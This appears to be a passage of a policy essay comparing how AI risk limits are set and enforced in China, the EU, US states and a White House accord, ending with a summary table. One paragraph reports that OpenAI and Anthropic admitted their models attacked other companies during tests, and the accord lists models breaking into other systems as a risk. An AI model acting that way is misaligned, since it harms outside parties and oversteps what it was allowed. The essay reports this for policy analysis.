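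China's 2025 standard includes similar wording next to its 90% limit, requiring providers to take technical measures to "improve" the accuracy of generated content and reduce its errors. The suggested test for harmful content is to ask the model questions and count the bad answers, whereas for accuracy the assessor checks whether the provider's documents include measures intended to improve it. A provider could therefore comply with the accuracy clause even if its model made more mistakes than the year before. This weakness comes from how the clause is written and checked, since the State Administration for Market Regulation could have required a comparison with the previous version's error rate.

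### Limits that developers write themselves

The main rules for advanced models let the developer choose the limit, but the European code restricts the form it can take. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, called tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding because it doesn't require a developer's thresholds to be measurable. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Like xAI's framework, this definition specifies a severity but no maximum probability. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

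New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Later amendments removed this vague, state-set limit and brought the law closer to California's, which relies on the developer's published framework. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 belongs to the same group of laws.

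The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The provider must reduce the risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. These duties won't apply until December 2027 for most sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

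Penalties in California and the EU differ far more than the criteria do. Only California's attorney general can sue under the law's framework requirements, for up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a pause that would cost a developer $5 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be 0.02% of the cost of pausing. For general-purpose models, the EU can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion.

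### When a limit becomes a goal

A law that enforces a developer's own framework can require only what the developer promised in it. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model if outside testers get past the model's safeguards in more than 1% of attempts. If the company releases a model after testers succeed in 3% of attempts, the attorney general needs only the test report and the release date to prove a breach.

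Suppose the company rewrites the sentence to say that it aims to reduce the success rate to 1%. This removes most of its legal duty, even though the measured risk is the same. A result of 3% would no longer break a promise. The attorney general would have to show that the company never tried or that it lied about its efforts, and a few meetings and a small research project might be a sufficient defence.

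A promise to keep safeguards at least as good as last year's would be easier to enforce than a stated aim to improve them. The attorney general could compare two test results, provided that the company used the same method both times. A goal with a rate, a date and a firm commitment to reach it would be as enforceable as a limit. Phrases such as "we aim to" and "where feasible" make a goal harder to enforce because they turn a promised outcome into an intention.

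Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, which turned several commitments into recommendations and goals, could affect the company's legal obligations as well as its reputation. The legal effect depends on which document counts as the company's framework under California law, since Anthropic maintains a separate one for the state. The attorney general can still enforce the firmer commitments if that document keeps them, but not if it adopts the softer wording, even though the law itself would be unchanged.

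This system also discourages companies from stating precise limits, because a developer can be fined for exceeding one, while a rival that promises to act responsibly takes much less legal risk. Legislators can ask for both enforceable minimums and ambitious goals. Supporters of goals could plausibly argue that companies will set more ambitious ones if missing them isn't an offence, but goals that nobody can enforce don't replace a minimum. The European requirement for measurable tiers helps because a signatory can't replace them all with aspirations and still comply with the code.

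Legislators could also require a notice period before a weaker limit takes effect, with an exception for limits that turn out to be badly designed. California's 30-day rule lets a company publish its reasons after the change, so it doesn't require advance notice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers. Each company should have internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as risks to monitor.

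These are all duties on management. The accord sets no maximum level of risk, no rate of improvement and no baseline. A company could follow all four steps, learn from its auditor that its models were becoming more dangerous, and release them anyway. Under the accord, companies should also promptly resolve the problems they find, so the company would need to justify the release.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't name an agency to supervise it, define who qualifies as an auditor or require companies to publish the results. The National Law Review concludes that failing to comply has no legal consequence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a different view, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies for breaking a public promise.

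The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it has long done so against companies that broke their own privacy promises. For a first deception it can usually obtain an order but not a fine, and the serious penalty comes if the company then violates the order. Facebook, for example, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. So although the accord itself has no penalties, a company that falsely told the public it was following the accord could face FTC action under older law.

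In such a case, the FTC could easily prove that a company had no external auditor or no board committee after saying it had both. It would struggle to prove that the company's controls were not "robust", the accord's main standard, because nobody has defined the word. The Cato Institute asks who would decide this and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. It worries that the vagueness gives the government too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. The same vagueness could protect a careless company that the government prefers to leave alone.

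The accord doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it, though courts might eventually treat its four steps as normal industry practice. The accord says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later. Legislators who did so would have a framework for checking controls, but would still have to choose a fixed level or a rate of improvement for the controls to achieve.

### European enforcement since August 2026

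The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

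According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and a second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, so it isn't clear how many developers had to answer the safety questions. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after both admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests.

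A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, demand corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. These accounts include no reports of a fine. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, so whether the AI Office can act may depend on when a model was released.

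Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reports. That position is reasonable, but it gives companies another reason not to disclose dangers. If regulators treat a company's warning as grounds to stop a release, they need another source of information about companies that give no warning. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and businesses that build on a developer's model can also submit complaints.

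The EU has also set a much simpler limit. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The legislature chose the limit, which is in effect zero, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. People and organisations can enforce the ban directly in court. The right to sue made Europe's air and water rules effective, but outsiders have no such clear way to enforce the limits that developers write.

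Even with a ban in force, the Commission began by requesting information. On the ban's first day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. It sent these questions under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms.

| Rule | Criterion | Who sets the number | Sanction | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Fixed: 90% of test answers free of listed risks | Standards bodies | Mainly through filing, which providers need for public services | 1,245 services filed; no reported action over a pass rate |
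| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fixed but indicative: one death per 10 million hours | Commission suggests it; manufacturer may use another | Refusal or loss of approval | No known case over the number |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Fixed: none allowed | EU legislature | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Compute thresholds | Trigger for duties, with no limit on risk | Legislatures | None for crossing | Determine which developers the laws cover |
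| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Relative: careful and competent drivers | No number in the Act | Fines; loss of authorisation | Full system planned for late 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Directional, without a rate | The organisation, for its own objectives | Loss of certificate | Private auditors, who rarely publish results |
| EU code of practice, under the AI Act | Limit chosen by the developer; relative test for lighter assessment | Developer | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the Act | Requests for information; no reported fine |
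| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Limit chosen by the developer | Developer | In California, up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty in California; New York's law starts in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Duties on management | Nobody | None in the accord | None known |

### What the first cases could show

The first penalties will probably concern missing documents, late answers or false statements, because these are the easiest violations to prove. A fine for failing to publish a framework would show that the law has some force, but not whether a developer is bound by its own threshold. To test that, a regulator would have to bring a case against a company that published a clear threshold, measured a result above it and released the model without the promised safeguards.

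The simplest enforcement case could come from California. If the attorney general won using a company's own test report, other developers would know that ignoring a number in a framework is legally dangerous. The company might argue that its threshold was only a guide, or that it had changed the framework in time. The court's ruling on those arguments would show how much freedom the wording leaves. A case over a missed goal would be just as useful, since it would test whether a phrase like "we aim to" creates any duty.

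In Europe, who sets the limit depends on whether the AI Office will reject a developer's acceptance criteria as too lenient. If the office only checks that the criteria exist and that the company followed them, the developer sets the limit. If it tells a company that a 3% success rate for attacks is too high, the office has begun to set the limit, and later developers can use the decision as a guide. Several such decisions could establish a common numerical limit without legislation.

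China's regulator could show whether the 90% minimum affects which filings are approved by publishing how many failed and on which test. A filing refused for scoring 88% on the regulator's own questions would show that it does. In Britain, the first decision to suspend an automated vehicle would probably force the government to say how safe a careful and competent driver is.

Researchers could also study how other companies respond to the first fine. They could save every developer's framework beforehand and compare it with the version in force a year later, counting how many limits were changed to goals and how many vague passages now include numbers. If a fine for exceeding a published limit led other developers to delete their own limits, legislators would have a strong reason to set the minimum themselves.
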